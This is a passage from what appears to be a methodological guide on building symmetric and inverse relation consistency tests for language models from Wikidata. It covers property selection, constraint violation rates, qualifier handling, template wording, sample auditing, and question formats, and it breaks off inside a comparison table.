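FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?statement pq:P2316 wd:Q62026391 }
```

Neither line is a good substitute for reading the list. In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) checked how well copies of Wikidata up to January 2021 followed its constraints. Only 5 of the 38 symmetric constraints they examined were mandatory, so the stricter line, which keeps only mandatory constraints, would have removed most of the list regardless of what the relations meant.

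The reverse statement was missing for 0.56% of statements under mandatory symmetric constraints, 1.25% under normal ones and 6.55% under suggested ones. These rates measure how thoroughly editors have filled in a relation, not whether the relation is symmetric, so it is better to keep the constraint status as a column in the results, as the first query does, than to filter by it.

### How many properties the queries return

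Shenoy and colleagues counted 38 properties with a symmetric constraint and 110 with an inverse constraint. Ferranti and colleagues reported 48 and 125, respectively, as of February 2023.

| Properties with the constraint | Symmetric | Inverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021, mandatory | 5 | 6 |
| January 2021, normal | 30 | 100 |
| January 2021, suggested | 3 | 4 |
| January 2021, total | 38 | 110 |
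| February 2023, total | 48 | 125 |

Some of the increase may come from differences in counting. For instance, Shenoy and colleagues left out properties that hold identifiers from other databases, though few of those would have a symmetric or inverse constraint. The number is probably even higher today, and running the first query is faster than looking for a published figure.

The figures for inverses count individual properties rather than pairs. If each of the 125 properties named one partner, there could be at most 62 mutual pairs, and every one-way declaration lowers that number. Wikidata had more than 10,000 properties in 2023, so fewer than 2% of them had either constraint, but those that did were heavily used. In January 2021, the 38 symmetric properties had about 7.1 million statements in total, and the 110 inverse properties had about 9.4 million.

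### When a property has no inverse constraint

Many relations have an obvious reverse reading but no inverse constraint. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) used a fallback for such cases in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, which studied whether 32 question-answering benchmarks ranked 20 ways of building a model in a similar order. They generated one of the benchmarks, WikidataSyntheticQA, from Wikidata triples. Each passage joins 50 triples with no attempt at natural prose, and each question is one of those triples with an element blanked out.

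To make the questions harder, their program sometimes replaces a relation with its inverse and swaps the two entities. For example, (Mae C. Jemison, employer, ___) can become (___, employee, Mae C. Jemison), and the answer to both is NASA. To find the inverse, the program first checks the property's constraints for an inverse constraint and, if there is one, takes the partner property from it. Otherwise, it looks for an *inverse label item* (P7087) and uses that item's label as the name of the reverse relation.

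The fallback, an inverse label item, gives a tester less to work with than an inverse constraint. The constraint leads to another property, which has its own facts and may have a constraint pointing back. The label item is only an ordinary entry with a suitable name, so the tester can use it to word a backward question but not to check how often editors have recorded the reverse facts.

For a consistency test, the label may be safer than the inverse constraint. If the label fits the original relation, the forward and backward facts are equivalent by definition. An inverse constraint may point to a broader relation, as when *mother* points to *child*. Liu and colleagues did not require the two properties to be listed as each other's inverse, and they had less reason to, because a poor match gave them only one awkward question among thousands. In a consistency test, a poor match could make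 a model's correct answers look contradictory. A tester can therefore start with the mutual pairs from the second query and use the labels to add more, checking each label by hand.

### Filtering the candidates

Reversing a triple puts its object in the subject's place, so the object must be an entity. This line, added to the first query, keeps only properties whose values are Wikidata items:

```
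?property wikibase:propertyType wikibase:WikibaseItem .
```

It removes *Sandbox-Lexeme* (P5188), a symmetric property whose values are dictionary words. Individual facts can also lack a usable value. If editors know that someone married but not whom, they can enter "unknown value" as the spouse, which leaves no second name to put in a question.

A relation also needs enough facts, because a small sample makes the estimated rate of contradictions very uncertain. *Postsynaptic connection*, a property linking nerve cells, had 7 statements when Shenoy and colleagues checked it. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of pairs, an estimate from a random sample of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points for a sample of 1,000.

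He et al. set a much higher minimum. They queried for symmetric constraints and kept only relations with more than 10,000 triples in Wikidata5M, a fixed subset of Wikidata with about five million entities. Six relations passed, and a further requirement reduced these to four. They needed many triples because they planned to group each relation's facts by how often the names occur in a model's training text. A tester who only wants an overall rate for each relation can accept far fewer facts and keep more relations. In either case, the tester should count triples in the dataset used to create the questions, since a relation that is large in Wikidata may be small in a subset.

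Both entities need names in the language of the test. Otherwise, the program that writes the questions can insert only a Q-number or a name in another script. He and colleagues removed brackets, underscores and extra spaces from the names in Wikidata5M. They then kept only names made up of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, and dropped any entity that had no name left. This filter is easy to automate, but it only roughly tests whether a name is English. It would reject "Beyoncé" and accept "Deutschland". It also removes more entities from countries where names tend to have accents, which could matter if a model knows less about those countries.

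Finally, the relation should be about the world, not about editing. Sandbox properties are for editors to practise with, and their values mean nothing. *Different from* (P1889) is symmetric, but its main use is to warn editors about entries that are easy to confuse. In WikiDP's copy of the entry for "symmetric property", a *different from* statement points to the entry for "symmetric constraint". A model asked whether two things with different names are different can say yes without knowing anything about them, and it will give the same answer when the names are swapped.

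*Together with* (P1706), the qualifier for people who shared an award, should also be excluded, because two names without the award don't make a complete fact. It had only 56 ordinary statements in the data that Shenoy and colleagues checked, and 93% of them had no matching reverse statement.

A SPARQL query cannot reliably separate facts about the world from notes to editors, but a list of about 50 properties is short enough for a person to read.

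### Declared relations or mined ones

Instead of relying on what editors have declared, a tester can look for symmetric and inverse relations in the facts themselves. If many pairs of entities have a relation *r*₁ in one direction and *r*₂ in the other, the two may be inverses, and if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the same relation, it may be symmetric. The usual measure is the share of *r*₁ facts that have a matching *r*₂ fact in reverse:

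share(*r*₁ → *r*₂) = (number of pairs with both *r*₁(*s*, *o*) and *r*₂(*o*, *s*)) / (number of pairs with *r*₁(*s*, *o*)).

A program can group the facts by the two entities they connect, count the pairs of relations that run in opposite directions within each group, and add up the counts over the whole graph. This avoids testing every combination of 10,000 properties separately.

To count as inverses, two relations need a high share of matching facts in both directions. Suppose a graph lists a mother and a father for each of 1,000 people, and lists each person as a child of both parents. All 1,000 *mother* facts have a matching *child* fact, so the share from *mother* to *child* is 100%. But only half of the 2,000 *child* facts have a matching *mother* fact, so the share from *child* to *mother* is 50%. A program that computed only the first share would wrongly report *mother* and *child*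 as inverses.

Mining can find relations that nobody has declared. Editors add constraints one at a time, and the rise from 38 to 48 symmetric properties in two years suggests that they hadn't finished in 2021, although some of the ten additions may have been new properties. Mining also works on graphs that have no declarations.

Two relations can usually hold together without one implying the other. In most countries, the capital is also the seat of government, so a program would find that "has the capital" and "is the seat of government of" match in nearly every case. In the Netherlands, however, the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. A model that accepts Amsterdam as the capital and rejects it as the seat of government is correct both times, but a test built from these two relations would record a contradiction. A single relation can also look symmetric when it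 isn't. Most large economies export to one another, but "A exports to B" doesn't imply that B exports to A.

Gaps in the data can also mislead a program. If the graph in the earlier example had left out most of the fathers, nearly every *child* fact would have had a matching *mother* fact, and the two relations would have looked like exact inverses. Gaps can also hide a relation that editors consider symmetric. For *scheduled service destination*, which records where an airport's flights go, 76% of the 1,718 statements that Shenoy and colleagues checked had no matching reverse statement. Any reasonable threshold would have excluded the relation. We can't tell from that figure alone whether editors had left out return flights or the relation isn't symmetric. Shenoy and colleagues similarly note that if a marriage appears on only one person's entry, either the second statement is missing or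 the first is wrong.

Across all symmetric properties, about 98% of statements had their reverse, and across inverse properties about 97% did. These high shares are not independent evidence that the declarations are correct, because Wikidata warns editors when a reverse statement is missing and editors respond by adding it. A declaration therefore helps create the pattern that a mining program would later find.

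The shares can also differ in a subset. He and colleagues write that Wikidata5M typically records a symmetric fact in only one direction. If so, a program that mined Wikidata5M would miss even *spouse* and *sibling*. But in one of their groups, 887 sibling facts run from a frequently mentioned person to a less frequently mentioned one, and 881 run the other way. These counts are close enough to suggest that many of the facts appear in both directions. The tester should check for such duplicates and keep one copy of each, so that no pair is counted twice.

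For Wikidata, then, the declarations are the better starting point, since each reflects somebody's judgement about what a relation means. Counting reversed pairs is still a useful check. A declared relation with a low share of reversed pairs may need another look, and an undeclared one with a high share may be worth adding. In both cases, a person has to decide whether one fact implies the other.

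### Query limits, dumps and dates

The two queries need little computation because they search only the entries for properties, which had about 72,000 constraints in 2023. Counting facts or reversed pairs takes much more and can exceed the public service's 60-second limit, as Ferranti and colleagues found when they checked some of the most frequently violated constraints. Shenoy and colleagues avoided the limit by downloading Wikidata and using their own software, but the median check of a symmetric property still took 69 seconds, and the slowest took almost nine minutes. A practical approach is to select the relations on the public service and count their facts on a downloaded copy.

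Wikidata publishes complete copies of its data, known as dumps. Shenoy and colleagues collected 311 weekly dumps from the Internet Archive, an online library. About two years' worth were missing there, and they recovered these only with help from Wikidata contributors. Others may therefore be unable to find a dump cited by its date, so a tester should keep a copy of at least the facts used in the test.

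A dump and the public service may also each have data that the other lacks, so a query that works on one needs to be tested on the other. Ferranti and colleagues found data about dictionary words on the service that they couldn't find in a dump. They also found that a query for everything with the type "Wikibase item" returned nothing on the service, although most of Wikidata consists of items.

The live data can change between checks. In 2022, Ferranti and colleagues searched for violations of one constraint and found eight, while Wikidata's own report listed seven. An editor had introduced the eighth after Wikidata generated the report. Lists of constraints change more slowly, but a tester who ran the first query in both 2021 and 2023 would have found about ten more properties the second time.

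The query service can create a short link to a query, and Ferranti and colleagues published such links for all their checks. A link stores the query but not its results, so anyone who follows it searches the current data. To make a selection repeatable, the tester should publish the results along with the query and the date it ran.

If the facts come from a fixed subset such as Wikidata5M, the record should include the subset's date, which may be years earlier than that of the list of relations. It should also include the minimum number of facts and the names of any relations the tester removed by hand, since rerunning the query won't reproduce those decisions.

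## Checking that the paired facts are really equivalent

A relation can pass every filter and still yield pairs of statements that aren't equivalent. The facts may be out of date, or the sentence a tester builds from a triple may not match the triple's meaning. Wikidata's constraint violations are a good place to start looking for problems, although many of them are harmless to a consistency test.

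### How often the reverse statement is missing

Shenoy and colleagues counted the statements that were subject to a symmetric or inverse constraint in January 2021 but lacked the required reverse statement.

| Constraint status | Symmetric: no reverse statement | Inverse: no reverse statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 42 (0.56%) | 133 (1.99%) |
| Normal | about 78,900 (1.25%) | about 210,000 (2.79%) |
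| Suggested | about 54,200 (6.55%) | about 95,400 (4.55%) |

For a few properties, the share of statements missing their reverse was far above these averages: 94% of the 201 statements with *has natural reservoir*, 88% of the 4,849 with *stepparent*, and 76% of those with *scheduled service destination*. The likely causes and the consequences for a test differ between these properties.

*Has natural reservoir* links a pathogen to a species that harbours it. If a virus has a bat as its reservoir, the bat is a reservoir of the virus, so the two facts are equivalent by definition. The rate is probably high only because few editors had filled in the animals' entries.

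*Stepparent* is more troublesome because CityGraph's copy of the entry for *child* includes a note against using that property for stepchildren. Editors should instead use *relative*, with a qualifier for the type of kinship. Without the qualifier, "Ben is a relative of Ann" doesn't imply that Ann is his stepmother, so the plain triples aren't equivalent.

*Scheduled service destination* isn't strictly symmetric. Some airlines fly in a triangle, from A to B to C and back to A, so each leg runs in one direction only.

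*Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, by Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, gives more recent figures, comparing copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023. In 2023, about 253,000 of the 8.2 million statements under symmetric constraints (3.1%) had no reverse, as did 338,000 of the 9.8 million under inverse constraints (3.4%). Shenoy and colleagues' totals for 2021 work out to 1.9% and 3.2%, respectively. The symmetric rate may have risen, but the two teams used different methods. Ferranti and colleagues' queries relied on the "wdt:" shortcut, which can make complete pairs look one-sided.

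The set of violations also changes quickly. By 2023, editors had resolved about 256,000 of the 322,000 inverse violations from 2019, so about 272,000 of the 338,000 in the 2023 copy were new. An old violation rate is therefore a poor guide to a current dataset. Someone has requested a monthly measure on Wikimedia Phabricator, but only for mandatory constraints.

A tester can compute a current rate for one relation with a SPARQL query like the one for one-sided marriages. In *Exercise Sheet 11*, Marx and Krötzsch (2026) also have students import all the *spouse* statements into a separate program and compare them there.

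### Missing facts and false facts

In June 2020, Wikidata had about 3,800 one-sided *spouse* statements. Each may indicate a missing fact or a false one, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which.

How editors repair such statements is some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator for a "fix this" button describes adding the missing statement as the usual repair for both types of constraint. Ferranti and colleagues found that this was true of inverse constraints, where 81% of repairs between 2019 and 2023 added the missing statement and 40% deleted the original (some did both). For symmetric constraints, however, 95% of repairs deleted the original statement and only 4% added its reverse.

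Editors sometimes delete statements because they are merging duplicate entries or moving a fact to a more suitable property, so it doesn't follow that 95% of one-sided symmetric facts are false. Shenoy and colleagues warn that a deletion doesn't by itself show that a statement was incorrect. These symmetric repairs numbered about 3.7 million, too many for people to have judged one at a time, so a few bulk clean-ups may account for most of them.

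A consistency test still works when the graph is missing the backward fact, because the tester writes the backward question from the forward fact.

A false fact in the graph doesn't break the equivalence, since both sentences are then false, but it can distort the results. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a test are false and the model correctly rejects both sentences in all of them. If the model contradicts itself on 20% of the true pairs, the measured contradiction rate will be only 18%. A tester who also uses the graph as an answer key will count the model's correct rejections as errors.

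The harmful case is a relation that isn't really symmetric, such as *scheduled service destination*.

One precaution against false facts is to keep only facts that the full Wikidata records in both directions. This discards few facts for most relations, but it is a weak check. The second statement may just be a copy of the first, so confirming a fact requires a source outside the graph. A user complains about this duplication in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inverse statements duplicate work, data, and may be out of sync*.

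Reverse links that shouldn't exist are also worth searching for. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) puts them in the same category as missing reverse links. If a graph lists Ann as Ben's parent and Ben as Ann's, at least one of the facts is false, and the tester should drop both.

### Marriages that ended, and other qualifiers

The writer H. L. Mencken married Sara Haardt in 1930, and she died in 1935. A question set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes "Who is Henry Lewis Mencken married to?", with Haardt as the correct answer. The triple behind the question has no date, and the template uses the present tense for everyone.

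In a yes-or-no test, the present tense allows two readings. The correct answer to "Is Mencken married to Haardt?" is "no" if the question is about today and "yes" if it is about his whole life. The forward and backward questions are equivalent only if the model reads both the same way.

The two directions of "is married to" may not be equivalent when only one partner is still alive. Suppose Ben has died and Ann hasn't. A model might answer "no" to "Is Ann married to Ben?" because she is now a widow, and "yes" to "Is Ben married to Ann?" because he was married to her when he died. The test would record a contradiction even though the model had every fact right.

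The simplest remedy is to ask "Is or was Ann married to Ben?" in both directions. Adding a year also works, as in "Was Ann married to Ben in 1995?" The tester should take the year from one statement and use it in both questions, because editors sometimes enter a marriage's end date on only one partner's entry. The tester could also use only current marriages between living people, but this discards most historical figures and depends on Wikidata being up to date.

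For other qualifiers, a tester has to decide whether they hold in both directions. Patel-Schneider and Martin propose giving each Wikidata qualifier a standard treatment in inference. They expect that most qualifiers should not carry over to the conclusion, so they make that the default. Dates are treated differently, and when an inference combines several statements, the conclusion holds from the latest start date to the earliest end date. Symmetry involves only one statement, so its dates carry over to the reverse unchanged. A tester can follow the same policy and include in the questions only the qualifiers that clearly hold in both directions.

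The qualifier *together with*, used for shared awards, is symmetric only inside another statement, so a question about it must include the award, as in "Roger Penrose received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics together with Andrea Ghez". The developer who raised this case on Wikimedia Phabricator also asked whether the two statements should have the same other qualifiers, such as the date. The Nobel example suggests that this depends on the qualifier, since the year is the same for both winners but Penrose received half of the prize money and Ghez a quarter.

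### The reading direction of property names

Wikidata's short property names are easy to read backwards. For example, the triple (Ann, child, Ben) means that Ann has a child, Ben, but it could be misread as meaning that Ann is a child of Ben. In CityGraph's copy, the property's description is "subject has object as child", and its alternative names include both "son" and "parent of". Both names fit the triple, although they look like opposites, because Ann's son is Ben and Ann is a parent of Ben.

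Property names that are plain nouns, such as *mother*, *child* and *employer*, usually take "has" before the noun. Names with a preposition, such as *part of*, take "is". A tester who uses the template "[subject] is the [property] of [object]" for both kinds will get "Ann is the child of Ben" when the fact is that Ann has a child, Ben.

The effect of a template that puts the names in the wrong order depends on whether one or both sentences in a pair are reversed. Suppose Ann is Ben's mother. If the forward sentence is wrongly "Ann is the child of Ben" and the inverse sentence is correctly "Ben's mother is Ann", a model that knows the family will reject the first and accept the second, so it will seem to contradict itself on every pair built this way. If both sentences are reversed, both are false, and a good model will look perfectly consistent while rejecting everything. With a symmetric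 relation, a reversed template does no harm because it only swaps the forward and inverse questions.

To catch such mistakes, the tester can fill each template with a few well-known facts and read the resulting sentences before running the test. A relation is also worth rechecking if its contradiction rate is near 100% or if the model rejects nearly every fact.

Family words cause a further problem because many of them specify sex. According to Semantic MediaWiki's documentation, the reverse of "father of" is "has male parent", not "son of". Carl can be the father of Beth, who isn't his son, and Ben can be the son of Ann, who isn't his father. This mismatch is worse than the one between *mother* and *child*, where at least one fact implies the other. Here neither does, so a score based on the pair would be meaningless.

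*Sibling* is symmetric, but a tester may replace it with "brother" to make the questions sound more natural. If Ben and Mia are brother and sister, "Ben is Mia's brother" is true but "Mia is Ben's brother" is false. Linguists call words like "brother" Strawson-symmetric, meaning they are symmetric as long as what the sentence takes for granted, here that the person called a brother is male, holds in both directions.

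Avoiding these words isn't always possible in other languages. Winter (2016), in *The Reciprocity-Symmetry Generalization*, notes that Hebrew has no gender-neutral noun for a sibling. A tester working in Hebrew would have to choose the right noun for each person or use only pairs of the same sex. *When Does Consistency Pay Off* (2026), a study of software that extracts facts from documents, uses a more general version of the second remedy, in which a rule can be limited to certain types of entity.

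### Symmetric words in psychology and linguistics

Even when the wording is correct, people don't treat the two directions as interchangeable. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) asked 69 students to choose between two phrases, and 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". In each of the other 20 pairs, most students also put the less prominent country first. Tversky observed that people say a son resembles his father rather than that the father resembles the son.

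He then had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of the same countries on a 20-point scale, with the names in opposite orders. Average ratings were higher when the more prominent country came second. Tversky explained this with a formula that treats each thing as a set of features. If *a* has the features *A* and *b* has the features *B*, then

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*).

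Here *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, *A* ∩ *B* is the set that both things share, and *A* − *B* is the set that only *a* has. The weights *θ*, *α* and *β* depend on the task. Exchanging *a* and *b* and subtracting gives

*S*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*b*, *a*) = (*α* − *β*)[*f*(*B* − *A*) − *f*(*A* − *B*)].

Tversky assumed that people focus on the thing named first, which makes *α* larger than *β*. The difference is then positive whenever *b*'s distinctive features are more prominent than *a*'s, as when *a* is North Korea and *b* is China. He concluded that similarity isn't a symmetric relation.

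The effect on ratings has been hard to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of animals and countries, including five of Tversky's pairs, and found no difference between the two orders. They found a difference only in a later experiment, in which each participant rated the pairs in both orders.

Lila Gleitman and three co-authors challenged the conclusion that "similar" isn't symmetric. In *Similar, and similar concepts* (1996), they found the same asymmetry for 20 words that seem clearly symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". By that reasoning, "equal" wouldn't be symmetric either, which is absurd. They attributed the asymmetry to sentence structure. People who read "The zup is similar to the rif" tended to think the rif was more important, more famous, older and bigger, although they knew nothing about either except its place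 in the sentence.

A sentence can convey more than the conditions under which it is true. Winter gives the example of the physicist Boris Podolsky, who wrote a famous paper with Einstein. "Podolsky collaborated with Einstein" is a natural way to draw attention to Podolsky's work. "Einstein collaborated with Podolsky" has a different emphasis, but it is hard to imagine a situation in which one sentence is clearly true and the other clearly false. The right answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on whether the sentence is true, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake.

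The tester can therefore check each relation by trying to describe a case where one sentence is true and the other false. Winter finds such cases for "hug" and "kiss", since Sue can hug Dan while he sleeps, and for "collide with". If Sue's car hits Dan's parked car, her car collided with his, but not the reverse.

The meaning of "collide" is disputed. Gleitman and Partee (2020) argue in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates* that the word requires only an impact in which at least one object was moving, and that the suggestion of fault comes from the speaker's choice of subject. The dispute is a good enough reason to avoid the word in tests.

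A quicker check, which Gleitman and Partee call a litmus test, is whether the word works with a joint subject, as in "Ann and Ben are siblings". This check isn't enough on its own, because it also accepts words that aren't always symmetric, such as "friend" and "opposed to". Ann can be opposed to Ben without Ben being opposed to Ann.

Most relations that testers are likely to use give equivalent paired facts. Gleitman and Partee class "sibling" as fully symmetric, and Winter's list of symmetric words includes "marry", "sibling" and "adjacent". In the 1996 study, people rated 40 words for symmetry from 1 to 5. "Marry" scored 4.78, close to the 4.89 for "equal", while "resemble" scored 4.11, "similar" 3.94 and "love" 2.44.

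The main doubt concerns relations that come in degrees. Similarity, unlike marriage, is one of these, so a "yes" depends on the model's threshold. If emphasis changes the apparent similarity even slightly, a borderline pair can cross that threshold. A tester should therefore leave out *similar to* and relations like it, or at least report them separately.

A sentence with a joint subject can also serve as a control. According to Trueswell and co-workers, the relation becomes symmetric again when both names have equal standing in the sentence, as in "North Korea and China are similar". If a model accepts "Diego and Raul Maradona are siblings" but rejects one of the directional versions, it has the fact and the wording caused the rejection. Emphasis alone would not predict the error in that example, because people prefer to put the more famous name second, whereas OLMo2-13B accepted the fact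 when Diego came first.

### Auditing a sample of pairs

Some bad pairs will remain after these checks, so the tester audits a random sample of the finished questions to estimate how many. Each relation is sampled separately, because a faulty template spoils every pair in its own relation and none in the others. A checker reads both sentences of each sampled pair in the exact wording the model will receive and looks up each one in a source outside Wikidata, such as a biography or a town's own list of twin towns. The checker shouldn't see the model's answers, which could sway a close decision. Having a second person independently check part of the sample also helps.

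| Verdict | Meaning | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | Sound pair | Keep |
| Both false | Sound pair, but the graph is wrong | Keep for consistency, drop from any accuracy score |
| Exactly one true | Bad pair | Count as an error and note which direction was true |
| Unclear | No good source, or an ambiguous sentence | Report separately |

Two sentences can both be true without being equivalent in general. For example, *child* and *mother* are inverses only when the parent is a woman. Such pairs can still be used for scoring, which requires only that the two sentences have the same truth value.

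Bad pairs can account for only part of the contradictions. Let *d* be the share of pairs that are discordant and *e* the share that are bad. A model that answered every question correctly would be discordant on all the bad pairs, so they contribute at most *e* to *d*. Genuine contradictions therefore make up between *d* − *e* and *d* of all pairs. If *d* is 20% and *e* is 2%, that is 18% to 20%.

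The same 2% matters much more for a better model. If only 3% of its pairs are discordant, bad pairs could explain two-thirds of them.

The estimate of *e* is uncertain. If two pairs in a sample of 100 are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. A sample of 100 with no bad pairs only rules out rates above about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pairs with no bad ones.

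When checking time is short, sampling the discordant pairs is more efficient, because they are the only pairs where a bad pair can be mistaken for a contradiction. Suppose a model is discordant on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and a checker examines 100 of those 200 and finds 8 bad pairs. About 16 of the 200 are then false alarms, and the corrected rate is 18.4% instead of 20%. The tester still needs the general sample to compare models, because each model has its own set of discordant pairs.

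If the audit reveals a faulty template or an unsuitable relation, the tester should fix it and audit a new sample, so that the published error rate describes the final questions. Deleting only the bad pairs found in the audit and then reporting no errors would be misleading, because the unchecked pairs contain bad ones at about the same rate. The tester should report the error rate next to the result, for example: "*Spouse*: 20% of pairs discordant; 2 of 100 audited pairs not equivalent (95% interval 0.6% to 7%)."

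## Turning each pair into questions

The tester must turn each pair of equivalent facts into questions for a model. For the Maradona brothers, the tester decides whether to ask for a name or for a yes or no, then chooses the wording, the names and the model's settings. Some of these choices can make a model that has every fact right appear to contradict itself.

### Recognition or generation

A recognition test states the fact and asks whether it is true, as in "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" A generation test gives one name and asks for the other, as in "Who is Diego Maradona's sibling?"

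Swapping the names in the recognition question gives an equivalent question, but swapping them in the generation question doesn't, unless each brother is the other's only sibling. Diego had several siblings, including Hugo, another professional footballer. A model could correctly name Hugo as Diego's brother and Diego as Raul's, but a tester who expected "Raul" as the first answer would record a failure.

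Suppose Ann and Ben have the same father but different mothers, and Ben's mother has four other children. Counting half-siblings, Ann has one sibling and Ben has five. The table shows how a model would do if it had complete information about both families and chose at random among the correct answers.

| Question | Correct answers | Chance of the expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is Ann's sibling? | Ben | 100% |
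| Who is Ben's sibling? | Ann and four others | 20% |
| Is Ann a sibling of Ben? | Yes | 100% |
| Is Ben a sibling of Ann? | Yes | 100% |

The generation test would show a mismatch 80% of the time even if every answer were correct. The problem remains when both people have the same number of siblings. In a family of six children, each child has five siblings, so the model would give the expected name in exactly one direction 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

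Real models probably favor some answers instead of choosing at random. A model asked about Raul is likely to name Diego, by far the most famous member of the family, but a question about Diego has no obvious answer. Most mismatches would then be in the same direction and look like a directional bias.

He and colleagues chose recognition for this reason. They point out that the probability of generating the object from the subject need not equal the probability of generating the subject from the object, unless the relation is one-to-one. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains more generally that a model generating an answer must divide its probability among all the correct ones, while a model validating answers can judge each separately. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, by Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), describes an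 older test that uses generation. One item is "Lisa Simpson is sibling of ___", with Bart as the answer. Lisa also has a sister, Maggie, so a model that answered "Maggie" could be marked wrong despite being correct.

Still, the big advantage of generation is that a model can't pass by always saying yes. Lucky guesses are also much rarer, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the name "Raul Maradona". Because of this difference, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects the scores on each type of test for chance before comparing them.

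The two formats can also lead to different conclusions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used both in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and found that most models had more trouble generating answers to reversed questions, but no more trouble recognising the answers. Testing only recognition could miss this difficulty.

There are several ways to make generation fairer:

- Ask for all of Diego's siblings and check whether Raul is on the list. This works less well for long lists, which a model may cut short.
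- Add enough detail that only one answer fits. Calderon and colleagues required this of every question and discarded the whole fact if any of its questions failed. The added detail may make one direction easier than the other.
- Offer a choice of names that includes only one sibling. Calderon and colleagues used three wrong options of the same type as the right one and shuffled the order. However, the wrong options should resemble Raul in one direction and Diego in the other, so the two questions may not be equally hard.
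- Let the model name a sibling, then ask a yes-or-no question in the other direction. If it names Hugo, ask "Does Hugo Maradona have a sibling named Diego Maradona?" A "no" is a contradiction however many siblings there are.

The last method adapts an idea from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), which checks whether a model accepts its own generated answers. The method's drawback is that the model's answers determine which facts are tested, and these will tend to be the facts it has learned best. For most purposes, recognition is the better main test, and generation can be added for relations that are close to one-to-one, such as *spouse*.

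### Wording the question

He et al. put every fact both as a question and as a statement. The format can matter a great deal, and its effect varies by model. For twin towns, Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more facts as statements than as questions, while Llama 3.1-8B did the opposite. Both formats are therefore worth running and reporting separately.

Language models can be biased toward answering "no" to yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings. In English, replacing a neutral choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. Braun had expected the models to lean toward agreeing, as people tend to in surveys. Most models answered "no" more often than "yes" even when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" had the opposite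 meaning. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

A leaning towards "no" applies to both directions, so it doesn't by itself favour one, but it can change one answer and not the other when the model is close to the borderline. One check is to include questions whose correct answer is "no". *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) produces these by replacing words with their opposites. For the Maradonas, the added questions could be "Is Diego Maradona unrelated to Raul Maradona?" and its reverse. A model that answers "no" both to these and to the sibling question is probably answering "no" regardless of what is asked.

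For a symmetric relation, the same template works in both directions. He et al. use the template "Does *s* border with *o*?" for borders. The wording is awkward, but equally so whichever place comes first, so any difference between the answers must come from the names and their order.

Inverse pairs lack this protection. "Acme employs Ann" and "Ann is employed by Acme" differ in the order of the names, but also in the form of the verb, and a model may simply have seen one form more often. He and colleagues left such relations out to avoid this. A tester who wants to keep them can write four sentences instead of two:

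| | Ann first | Acme first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Employer" | Ann's employer is Acme. | Acme is Ann's employer. |
| "Employee" | Ann is an employee of Acme. | Acme has an employee named Ann. |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the order, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the word.

Reading a property name backwards can also make the answer key wrong. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) give the model a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage and ask for the relation from Aage to Niels. The options are "child", "father" and an unrelated relation, and the expected answer is "child". But one version of the prompt also includes Wikidata's description of *child*, "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". By that description, the relation from Aage to Niels is "father", so a model that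 followed it would be marked wrong.

Efeoglu and Paschke's test measures reading rather than memory, since the sentence contains the answer. They can therefore replace the names with invented ones, or with "XXX" and "YYY", to see whether the model's familiarity with the people affects its answers. A test of memory can't use this control, because without the real names there is no fact for the model to recall.

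### Names and the any-variant rule

Raul Maradona also goes by Lalo, and a model may know him better by that name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) measured how much names matter by asking 13 models for the same fact under different names taken from Wikipedia's redirects. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changes of spelling or punctuation did little harm, while aliases and abbreviations changed many more answers, and sometimes the less official name worked better.

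He and colleagues dealt with this by choosing up to six names at random for each entity and trying every combination, for up to 36 (6 × 6) versions of each question. They counted a fact as recognised if the model said "Yes" (or "True") to any version. This is meant to keep an obscure alias from hiding a fact that the model knows under other names.

The cost is that a model gets up to 36 chances to say yes by mistake. Suppose it has a 5% chance of accepting a false statement each time, and the chances are independent. The probability of at least one false yes is

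1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 95% of the time on each version would "recognise" 84% of false facts. In practice, a model that rejects one version will tend to reject the others, and if its answers always matched, the rate would stay at 5%. The true rate lies somewhere between and can only be measured by testing false facts, but He and colleagues tested only true ones.

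This is a particular problem for recognition. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues also took the best result over many paraphrases, but they asked for a name, which a model would rarely get right by luck even in 36 attempts.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares four rules for combining answers to different wordings of a question, which also work for names. The table shows each rule applied to 36 independent versions.

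| Rule | False fact, 5% chance of "yes" each time | True fact, 80% chance of "yes" each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
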